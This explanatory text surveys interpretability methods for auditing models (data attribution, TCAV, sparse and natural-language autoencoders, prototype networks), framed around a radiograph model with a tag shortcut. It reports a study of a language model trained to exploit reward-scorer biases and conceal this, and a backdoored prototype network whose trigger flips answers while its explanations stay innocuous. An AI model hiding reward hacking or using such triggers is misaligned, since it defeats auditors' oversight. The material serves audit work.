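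Until recently, attribution methods scored poorly on large networks. The best result so far comes from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which differentiates through the entire training run instead of approximating from its end. In tests that dropped random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. When the language model Gemma-2B was fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

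Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, using 400 retrained models:

| Method | Needed besides the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A training run the auditor can repeat exactly | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | One checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint | 0.184 |

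MAGIC is accurate, but according to Ilyas and Engstrom, explaining each case takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the predictions worsen as more data are dropped. It also requires a training procedure in which slightly changing an example's weight only slightly changes the result, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement.

It has nevertheless worked on a larger language model. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly on biosecurity material, and used MAGIC to score each token (a word or part of one) by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

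Methods that work from checkpoints can also be made more accurate by accounting for the optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that these methods usually assume plain gradient descent, although most modern models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's steps and carries over momentum from earlier ones. They corrected for this and compared the estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. An auditor should therefore ask how the provider trained the model before trusting a published accuracy figure.

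### Why the formula and retraining disagree

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining for five networks that classify handwritten digits. The rank correlations with retraining from scratch were all weak, between −0.08 and 0.12. Each was computed from only 20 randomly chosen deletions, so the individual figures are noisy.

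They traced the gap to five sources, of which three dominated. First, the formula describes a small move away from the existing parameters, but a network's loss has many low points, so training from a fresh start can end somewhere quite different. Second, practitioners add a "damping" term to make the Hessian invertible, which keeps the estimate close to the existing parameters. Third, most training stops before reaching a low point, so some of the change on retraining comes from further training. The other two sources, approximating a curve by a straight line and solving only roughly for the inverse Hessian, were much smaller.

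Koh and Liang earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network. They tested only the 100 most influential examples and restarted training from the finished parameters, which probably explains much of the difference. Most random examples have almost no effect, and ranking near-zero effects is hard for any method.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula instead gives a good estimate of what happens when the trained model is adjusted to do worse on *z* while its other predictions and its parameters stay close to what they were. For the same five networks, the influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the result of that adjustment. This is good enough for finding mislabelled or unusual examples, but it is a poor basis for telling a hospital that retraining the model without certain images would remove the fault.

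Two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently, because they start from different random parameters and see the examples in a different order. No training example explains that difference. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore separate two questions: how this particular model would have turned out with different data and everything else fixed, and how a newly trained model would turn out on average. MAGIC's high scores are for the first question, which is the right one for explaining a model already in use, but a hospital considering a retrained replacement needs the average over several runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn's full version can give two identical examples different scores because training used them at different times, a problem the checkpoint version does not have.

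The effect of one example in a large dataset is usually tiny. Groups have larger effects, but the estimates become less accurate as the group grows. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation increased sharply as they removed more examples. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

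### Influential and merely similar examples

Checking that influential examples resemble the case being explained is not enough to validate them, because a method that simply searched for similar images would pass the same check. Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a network to recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. In a classifier of handwritten digits, some images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7. In their formula, influence depends on more than similarity. An example has more influence if the model still fits it badly, and less if many other examples would keep the parameters close to their current values without it.

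Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influential examples have the relevant property. They identified every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical feature in a language model's training data, trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the test cases that only the first model got right. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each case had the feature. With the best method, the share was 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". For facts about the world it was at most 35%.

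Many of the other sentences were still related. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". A keyword search, which doesn't use the model at all, found reflexives 100% of the time, though it did worse than influence methods on two of the other three grammatical features. These were small models, each trained only once. Even so, an auditor should not rule out a suspected feature because it is missing from a top-ten list, and should run a plain similarity search for comparison.

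A few training examples can also rank near the top of the list for almost any case. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients get inflated scores. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists for this reason. Comparing the lists for several unrelated radiographs would reveal such examples.

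### What the provider has to supply

All these methods require access to the model's parameters and to the training data in the form used for training, with the original labels and image processing. TracIn works best with several checkpoints and the step sizes. Pruthi and colleagues warn that using the final model alone can give noisy results because its gradients are small. TRAK and MAGIC also require the training code and enough computing power to run it.

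If the provider withholds the training data, an auditor with checkpoints can still compute TracIn scores for other images by treating them as training examples. For the radiograph model, the auditor could use their own set of tagged and untagged hand radiographs. The scores would show which kinds of image push the model towards "pre-puberty", but not which images the provider trained it on. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final parameters, methods like MAGIC can cover only fine-tuning that the user carries out.

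If a provider offers to run the analysis itself and hand over the scores, the auditor should specify the method in advance and ask for the scores to be checked against retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data.

### Tagged images at the top of the list

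Suppose 98 of the 100 training images that most influenced the model's prediction for the tagged teenager have the tag. Every pre-puberty training image has the tag, so the count would be much the same if the model had merely misread the teenager's bones.

A better comparison is to compute the scores for the same radiograph with and without the tag, and subtract one set from the other. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast between sentences that differed only in the feature of interest, and it was essential for two of their four grammatical features. If the model ignores the tag, the two sets of scores should be nearly the same. If the tagged training images gain a lot of influence when the tag is added, the model probably learned to respond to the tag from them. The auditor should compute the scores for the log-odds of "pre-puberty" instead of the loss, because the loss gradient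 shrinks towards zero once the tag has made the model almost certain.

At a real hospital the pattern would be less tidy, which would make it easier to separate the tag's effect from that of bone age. If 60% of the pre-puberty images had the tag but 95 of the 100 most influential pre-puberty images did, bone age alone would be hard-pressed to explain the excess. This would still not prove that the model relies on the letters, because tagged images may come from one machine with its own contrast and sharpness. Identifying which features matter within those images is a separate step.

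Finding no excess of shortcut images among the top-ranked examples would be weak evidence that the model is sound. When hundreds of images teach the same shortcut, each has little influence alone, so a few mislabelled or badly exposed radiographs could easily outrank them all. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists redundancy among the causes of poor attribution in language models.

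The auditor could instead measure the effect of the tagged images as a group. Deleting them would leave the model with no pre-puberty examples, so it makes more sense to erase the tags and keep the images and their labels. Koh and Liang extend their formula to edited examples by subtracting the influence of the edited image from that of the original. With so many edits at once, though, retraining is safer, and it takes perhaps five runs with different random starts instead of thousands. If Adebayo and colleagues' score falls from above 0.85 to below 0.1 in every run, the tags in the training data caused the reliance. If it stays high, the auditor should check whether the editing missed some tags, or whether it left a visible patch that the new models learned to use instead.

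## Concept-based methods: which ideas the output depends on

Retraining the radiograph model on images with the tags erased would show where the fault came from, but it requires the supplier's data, code and cooperation. With concept-based methods, the auditor can look for a representation of the tag in the finished model. This requires the model's activations and usually some example images, which the auditor can make by pasting tags onto hand radiographs from any source.

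### TCAV, step by step

The best-known of these methods is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For the concept "hospital tag" and the class "pre-puberty", it works like this:

1. Collect radiographs with the tag and random radiographs without it. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures.
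2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the network's computation.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the tagged images, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each of a set of pre-puberty radiographs, calculate how fast the pre-puberty score rises as the activations move along *v*.
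5. Count the share of radiographs for which it rises. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat everything with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v \qquad\qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of radiographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of radiographs}}$$

where *a(x)* stands for the activations and *h* for the rest of the network, from that layer to the pre-puberty score.

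Take an invented layer with only two activations. They average (4, 5) on tagged radiographs and (1, 1) on untagged ones. A very simple linear classifier puts its boundary midway between the averages, so its direction is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. Five pre-puberty radiographs then give:

| Radiograph | Gradient of the pre-puberty score | *S(x)* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.1 |
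| B | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| C | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 |
| D | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.6 |
| E | (0.5, −1.0) | −0.5 |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Step 6 is necessary because even two random sets of images yield a direction. In tests, this step led Kim and colleagues to reject a high score for "dotted" as a concept behind the class "zebra".

The score counts only signs, so a direction that hardly changes the output could also score 0.8, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that the tag accounts for 80% of the decision. This hospital's pre-puberty radiographs also already have the tag, so a small step towards "more tag" may leave the model's output unchanged, as happened with the plain gradient. It therefore makes sense to repeat step 4 on untagged radiographs of older children.

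Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on a fault much like the tag. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people also looked at heat maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, close to chance. The TCAV result is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues already knew to test for captions.

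They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. At the mild grade, the model was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, which was consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases too high. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight at the mild grade.

### What a model stores and what it uses

TCAV produces evidence for two claims. If the linear classifier in step 3 does well on new images, the concept is readable from the activations. The derivative in step 4 is evidence about whether the output depends on the concept. A network's activations can encode the tag simply because the tag is in the picture, even if it has no effect on the output. In the chest networks of Achara and colleagues, for example, patients' sex was almost as readable in the network trained on balanced data as in the one that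 relied on it heavily.

Some methods give better evidence that a model represents a concept but no better evidence that its output depends on that concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network may have no single direction for a concept. For example, a model that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras can keep tigers and zebras in separate clusters, with no straight boundary that divides both from the lions and cows. They therefore represent the concept "striped" as a region of activation space and report the share of a class's images that fall inside it. Calculating this share doesn't involve a derivative of the output, so if every pre-puberty radiograph has the tag and the model registers the tag at all, the share will be close to 1 whether or not the output depends on the tag.

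The derivative can mislead too, because a direction may represent more than the concept it is named after. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a network trained on synthetic images of coloured shapes, in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV correctly gave high scores to stripes and triangles, but it also gave a high score to red. The network probably did not use red, since it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. More likely, the direction for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle", so moving along it raised the class score. When red and triangles always appeared together, the two directions were almost identical.

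The radiograph model is in the same situation, with the tag in place of red and pre-pubertal bones in place of triangles. If an auditor uses tagged training images as positive examples and other training images as negatives, the resulting direction will mix the tag with young bones, and even a sound model could score high for "hospital tag". Pasting the tag onto radiographs from every age group, and using the same radiographs without it as negatives, removes this confounder from the examples. The model may still represent the tag and young bones together, since they never appeared separately in training. Nicolson and colleagues recommend measuring how similar the concept directions are before interpreting any scores. Editing the activations and observing how the output changes would be a more direct check.

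### Choosing examples and layers

The negative examples can matter as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and tested clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and possible shortcuts, such as a ruler or dark corners in the image. With random images as negatives, their linear classifiers recognised the clinical concepts with only 50–65% accuracy. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the directions for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often the most similar, probably because they shared negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores for the clinical concepts.

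The shortcuts were much easier to recognise, at 80–90%. An auditor of the radiograph model should expect the same imbalance. If "hospital tag" scores high and "wrist" shows no effect, the wrist result may only mean that the examples did not capture how the model represents wrists.

A concept direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. When Nicolson and colleagues built a direction from examples with stripes on the left, it represented stripes on the left, and its score could differ from that of a direction for stripes on the right. A direction fitted to tags in the upper-left corner might therefore miss the model's response to a tag in the lower right. An auditor can fit one direction per corner to find out whether the model responds to the tag only in its usual place.

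Layers can give contradictory results about a concept's influence even when the concept is readable in all of them. In the synthetic data, the classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet for one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The influence of the ruler in the melanoma images also changed direction between layers, and Nicolson and colleagues could draw no conclusion about it. Layers split evenly on the direction of influence in only 5.5% of cases for the synthetic data and 2.1% for a network trained on ordinary photographs, but partial disagreement was more frequent. If a supplier reports a reassuring score from a single layer, the auditor should ask for the scores from the other layers.

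### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks of. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without a list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$a(x) \approx b + \sum_j c_j(x)\, d_j$$

The *d*ⱼ are the learned directions, *b* is a constant, and most of the *c*ⱼ are zero for any given input. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, which is meant to make each direction correspond to one recognisable idea.

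Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the training requires this. Someone has to name each direction afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The usual test is how well the name predicts where the direction will be active, but a name can pass by describing something that merely occurs alongside what the direction responds to.

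For the radiograph model, the auditor might find a direction whose most strongly activating images all show pre-puberty hands and a hospital tag. The names "hospital tag" and "small hand bones" would fit those images equally well. Checking the direction's activation on tagged radiographs of older children could help the auditor choose between the names, but the auditor would still need to test whether the direction affects the model's output.

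Sparse autoencoders also have unpredictable gaps in what they cover, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked an AI auditing agent to find the root cause of a fault planted in a language model. The model's makers had trained it to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had directions for individual symptoms, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea behind them, and it did not reliably help the agent in any set-up. So the absence of a "tag" direction would be poor evidence that the model ignores tags.

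### Tools that describe activations in words

Researchers have recently trained language models to describe the activations of other language models in words. An activation oracle takes activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), opens with an example in which a model plays a game where it must hint at the word "tree" without using it. Given the model's activations, the oracle names the word.

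An oracle lets the auditor ask directly about a suspicion, but its answer may be a guess based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by about 10 percentage points. The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answers would then look accurate but reveal only what the auditor could have read in the transcript.

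Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations without being given a question. One copy of the target model turns a set of activations into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both copies first learn from notes that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about passages of text, and are then rewarded for accurate reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.5 was told to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of each passage, and its guesses may bias the later descriptions. Without this first stage, some runs produced gibberish that the second copy could still decode. The finished versions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Both parts are copies of the target model, so the method does not carry over directly to a model that cannot write, such as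 a radiograph classifier.

The descriptions have been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In the test with the planted fault, agents with these descriptions could find the root cause without access to the training data. The layer mattered here too, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular symptoms but not the underlying idea.

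Individual statements are much less reliable. The descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has just read, and training did not reduce this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so covering a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A supplier that often updates its model may need to retrain these tools less often, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that they lose little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model.

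Šekrst and Geld object to the reconstruction test. They imagine a description with two claims: that a state is active on words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activations, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy, and none of the claims went beyond the input text to what the model was doing with it, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

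Their other evidence is stronger. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, its answers changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that this ties the state to the choice but don't think it shows the state is a belief.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested both kinds of claim on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The results were good for claims about what the model stores. For example, the model usually identified the native language of an essay's author more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. A short final stage of training that rewarded true statements also reduced false ones.

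To test whether a description could reveal what the model uses, they gave it multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and checked whether the description showed that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements to the method nor longer training helped much. They also cite tests in which several tools of this kind were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An auditor can reasonably use a description to decide what to test next, but should not report it as the reason for an output.

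### DDxBasis and the green dot

It is also possible to build a classifier so that its concepts add up to its output. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, did this in November 2026 for five medical tasks, including skin lesions and chest radiographs. They started from a large pretrained image encoder, whose parameters they left unchanged, and trained a layer of 144 concepts on top of it without labelling any of them. Each concept *u* has a presence *g*ᵤ between 0 and 1, and the score for class *k* is a plain sum:

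$$\ell_k(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{144} g_u(x)\,W_{uk} + b_k \qquad (W_{uk} \ge 0)$$

Because 144 concepts are too many to weigh, a second step sorts them into a few axes (six for skin lesions). Each axis contrasts two groups of diagnoses, such as melanoma and the harmless growths that resemble it. The axes' contributions plus the constant *b*ₖ add up exactly to the original score, so a shortcut must appear in the contribution of at least one axis.

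To test this, Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on skin images before training. In the strong version, 90% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions had the dot; in the weak version, 80% and 10% did. They then moved the dot onto other classes in the test images.

| | Strong shortcut | Weak shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the dot moved to other classes | 25.1 points | 11.5 points |
| Share of the dot's evidence for melanoma on one side of one axis | 83% | 74% |
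| Accuracy on these images before removing that axis | 58.1% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy on these images after removing it | 78.0% | 80.5% |

A model trained without dots scored about 85% on the same images, so removing the axis recovered most of the lost accuracy. Removing it also raised accuracy on images without dots, by 1.6 and 1.2 points, while removing the best alternative axis lowered accuracy. Before the sorting step, the dot's influence was spread over 12 concepts, which differed between training runs.

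Removing the axis changed the answers in the expected way, which is good evidence that the model used the dot. A separate model that matches images with text named the axis "a green dot", but it chose from a fixed list of terms, so it could give that name only because someone had put green dots on the list. For real shortcuts, Huang and colleagues compared the axes with records of how each image was taken. One chest axis followed the direction of the X-ray beam, which differs between standing patients and sicker ones X-rayed in bed. The model ranked patients much better when the beam direction was the usual one for their diagnosis (an AUC of 0.88) than when it was not (0.66).

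DDxBasis explains models built in this way, but the hospital already has a different kind of model. Replacing it with a DDxBasis version would give the auditor a new model to examine but little information about what the old one had been doing.

Many credit and fraud models are ensembles of decision trees, which have no layers of activations to search for concepts. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) trains a second model to predict which concepts fraud analysts would see in a transaction and to imitate the original model's score as a weighted sum of those concepts. On data from an online retailer, the imitated score differed from a tree ensemble's score by about 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

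However, the weights come from a network that sees the whole transaction, so they can carry information that none of the named concepts contains. Two models can also agree closely on average and still rely on different information. An auditor who uses such an imitation should compare it with the original on cases where the suspected shortcut and the legitimate evidence support opposite conclusions.

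## Prototypes: which known cases the model treats as similar

Concept-based methods depend on someone naming the right concept. Prototype methods instead show the auditor known cases that resemble the one in question, a comparison most people can understand quickly. But researchers use the word "prototype" for three things that differ in how much they involve the model under audit.

| | Dataset prototypes | Activation prototypes | Built-in parts |
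|---|---|---|---|
| What they are | Whole examples that summarise a dataset | Whole examples that are typical according to a trained model's activations | Patches of training images that the model stores and compares with each input |
| Where similarity comes from | The inputs themselves, such as pixels | The activations at one layer | The activations, as a step in computing the output |
| Use with an existing model | Possible, but they describe its data | Possible, with access to activations | Not possible without training a new model |

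### Examples that summarise the data

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, looks for a small set *S* of examples that together resemble the whole dataset. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The method needs a kernel *k*, which is a function that scores the similarity of two examples, for instance 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. It then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

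$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term rewards examples that resemble many of the *n* examples in the dataset. The second penalises choosing examples that resemble each other.

In an invented dataset of six radiographs, four show small hands and two show large ones. The similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. MMD-critic adds one example at a time, choosing whichever gives the highest *J*. A single small hand gives 0.20 and a single large hand gives −0.27, so it starts with a small hand. A second small hand would raise *J* to 0.30, but a large hand raises it to 0.42, so MMD-critic adds a large hand next.

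Prototypes are typical examples and leave out unusual ones, so MMD-critic also returns "criticisms", which are varied examples from regions of the data that the prototypes over-represent or under-represent. If a few older children in the data had tagged radiographs, those images would be useful criticisms because they show the tag without young bones. With a pixel-based kernel, though, a small tag hardly changes the similarity between two radiographs, so MMD-critic would probably not select these images.

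Nothing in *J* refers to the model under audit, so a model that relies on the tag and one that relies on the bones would get the same prototypes from the same dataset. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2017) presents ProtoDash, which extends the idea by weighting each prototype and by choosing examples from one dataset to represent another. An auditor could use it to find the training radiographs that best represent the hospital's current patients, and to see whether any of them represent those patients well. This is a useful check on the data, but not on the model.

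Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also ran a small pilot study in which people assigned new animal pictures to the right group. Accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 55% with the same number of randomly chosen pictures. Jitkrittum (2017), in a presentation of the same title, notes that only three or four people took part. The task also measured how well participants understood the groups in the data, not whether they could recognise what a model relies on.

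### Typical examples in activation space

A kernel computed from activations instead of pixels measures how similar two images are in the model's representation. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo did this with pictures of dogs, each represented by 2,048 numbers from a pretrained network. An auditor could run a few thousand hand radiographs through the hospital's model, record the activations at one layer, and use MMD-critic to choose typical examples for each age group. For any new radiograph, the auditor would then look up the typical example with the closest activations. None of this requires retraining the model or using images from its training set.

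The result describes similarity at that layer, which may differ from similarity in what determines the output. Suppose a layer has two activations and the output depends only on the second. The new radiograph is at (0, 0), typical example A is at (3, 0) and typical example B is at (0, 1). B is closer, but only A gets the same output as the new radiograph. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that prototypes found after training take no part in the model's computation, so explanations based on them are not always faithful. The nearest examples also may not be the ones that most influenced training.

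### Parts learned inside the model

Chen, Li and colleagues' solution was to build the comparison into the model. Their network, ProtoPNet, classifies an image in four steps:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing between 128 and 512 activations.
2. The network compares every cell with each of its stored prototypes, which are lists of activations of the same length. It has ten prototypes per class.
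3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It adds up these similarities for each class, using weights learned in training.

In symbols,

$$s_j(x) = \max_{z}\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{score}_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,s_j(x)$$

where *z* runs over the cells, *p*ⱼ is a prototype and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a stored head with a similarity of 6.5 and its wing matched a stored wing with 4.4. Both counted towards the correct species.

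Training encourages each image to have at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class, and keeps its cells away from the prototypes of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class, so the network can display a real picture for it. On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and for two of the six networks it was more accurate.

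The hospital tag satisfies these training rules perfectly, because every pre-puberty image has it and no other image does. A ProtoPNet trained on the hospital's data could well store the tag as a prototype, where the auditor would see it. Chen, Li and colleagues also remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, since these usually show background. A tag prototype would pass this filter, because all its nearest patches would come from the pre-puberty class.

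But the hospital doesn't use a ProtoPNet. As with DDxBasis, converting its model would produce a different model. Even if the engineers froze the existing layers, they would still replace the step that turns activations into an answer, so the converted model might rely on the tag when the deployed one does not, or the reverse. If a supplier presents prototype explanations from a converted model, the auditor should ask which of the two models the hospital will run. The auditor would have to test the converted model from scratch before signing it off.

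### Karolczak and Stefanowski's argument

Karolczak and Stefanowski argued in *Overlooked and Underutilized* (November 2026) that prototypes check an aspect of a model that other explanations miss. They write about tabular data, such as loan applications, and treat each possible input as a point in a space.

- Feature importance shows which axes of the space matter, such as income and debt.
- Counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to an input that would alter the output, show where the decision boundary is. An example is the income at which a refusal becomes an approval.
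- Prototypes show which regions of the space real cases occupy.

It makes sense to use counterfactuals and prototypes for different purposes. A counterfactual can be correct about the model's decision boundary and still describe an impossible person, such as Karolczak and Stefanowski's example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. Comparing it with typical cases would expose the problem.

Their claim about spurious signals is harder to accept. They write that prototypes confirm that a model is interpolating between known examples and not "extrapolating based on spurious correlations in sparse regions". They argue for this claim but don't show it experimentally. They propose no new method, and they acknowledge that the benefits for human reasoning are "largely unproven" in high-stress practice.

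The radiograph model is a counterexample. Every pre-puberty training image has the tag, so a new tagged radiograph of a young child lies among many known cases, not in a sparse region. A model that uses only the tag would interpolate between those cases very successfully. The argument fails for a shortcut that is common in the training data, though it may hold for a correlation that the model picked up from a handful of odd cases.

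Karolczak and Stefanowski also expect a strange prototype to prompt people to check more carefully. That could work for one of their examples, a credit model that combines an applicant's ID number with the time of application. But the radiograph model's prototypes for "pre-puberty" would be radiographs of pre-pubertal hands, which a radiologist would expect to see, so they would be unlikely to prompt a closer check.

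The evidence so far is discouraging for a further claim, that an input far from every prototype is a warning that the model is guessing. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained PIP-Net, a later prototype network that should abstain on unfamiliar inputs, to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. The models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar on average and never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the better results that PIP-Net's developers reported.

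Prototypes also pose practical problems for credit models. Karolczak and Stefanowski say that no general method yet learns prototype parts from tabular data, so the prototypes have to be whole examples. These can have hundreds of columns, and showing a real applicant's record may violate that person's privacy. *This part looks alike this* (2025) shortens the comparison by multiplying each feature's importance for the new case by its importance for the prototype, then marking the features whose product is above average. This helps identify what links the two cases, but the result can be no more reliable than the importance scores.

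### Alike to a person, alike to the model

A prototype explanation shows pictures that the model treats as similar, but the model may have matched them for a different reason than the one a viewer sees. Baniecki and Biecek demonstrated this with ProtoViT, a prototype network that recognises bird species. They searched car photographs for the patches whose activations were closest to those of the stored bird parts, replaced the bird parts with those patches, and briefly retrained the network.

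| Underlying network | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

In one explanation, the strongest evidence for the species was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. The network's accuracy gave no sign of this. The experiment shows that very different pictures can serve the same function inside a network, so a plausible picture is weak evidence about what the network responds to. It doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are equally misleading, because Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the network and the retraining could compensate for poor matches. A prototype's picture also leaves open whether the match depends on colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ...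 Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to fill this gap by explaining the prototypes themselves.

The box around a matching patch can also mislead. ProtoPNet reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells, so each cell nominally covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The software draws the box by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the image and putting a rectangle around the highest values. But each cell's activations have passed through many layers that mix in information from neighbouring cells. Le, Nguyen and colleagues warn in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a November 2026 survey of medical imaging, that a displayed patch may therefore depend on pixels outside its box.

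If the radiograph model were a ProtoPNet, the tag in the corner could help raise the similarity between a box around the wrist and a prototype. The prototype would come from a pre-puberty training image, which also had a tag, but the display would show only the two wrists. To check, the auditor could erase the tag from the new radiograph without changing anything inside the box, and see whether the similarity falls.

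A malicious supplier could deliberately hide such a dependence. Baniecki and Biecek retrained PIP-Net so that a small pattern in any corner of an image would reverse its answer but barely change the explanation. The pattern changed the answer for 75–84% of bone X-rays and 82–91% of skin images, depending on the underlying network. The explanations often highlighted ordinary-looking bone or skin instead of the pattern. In a second version, they trained the network to produce misleading evidence for the new answer, and the pattern changed the answer for up to 97% of skin images. Looking through all the prototypes did not reveal the fault, because the software displayed them using images without the pattern.

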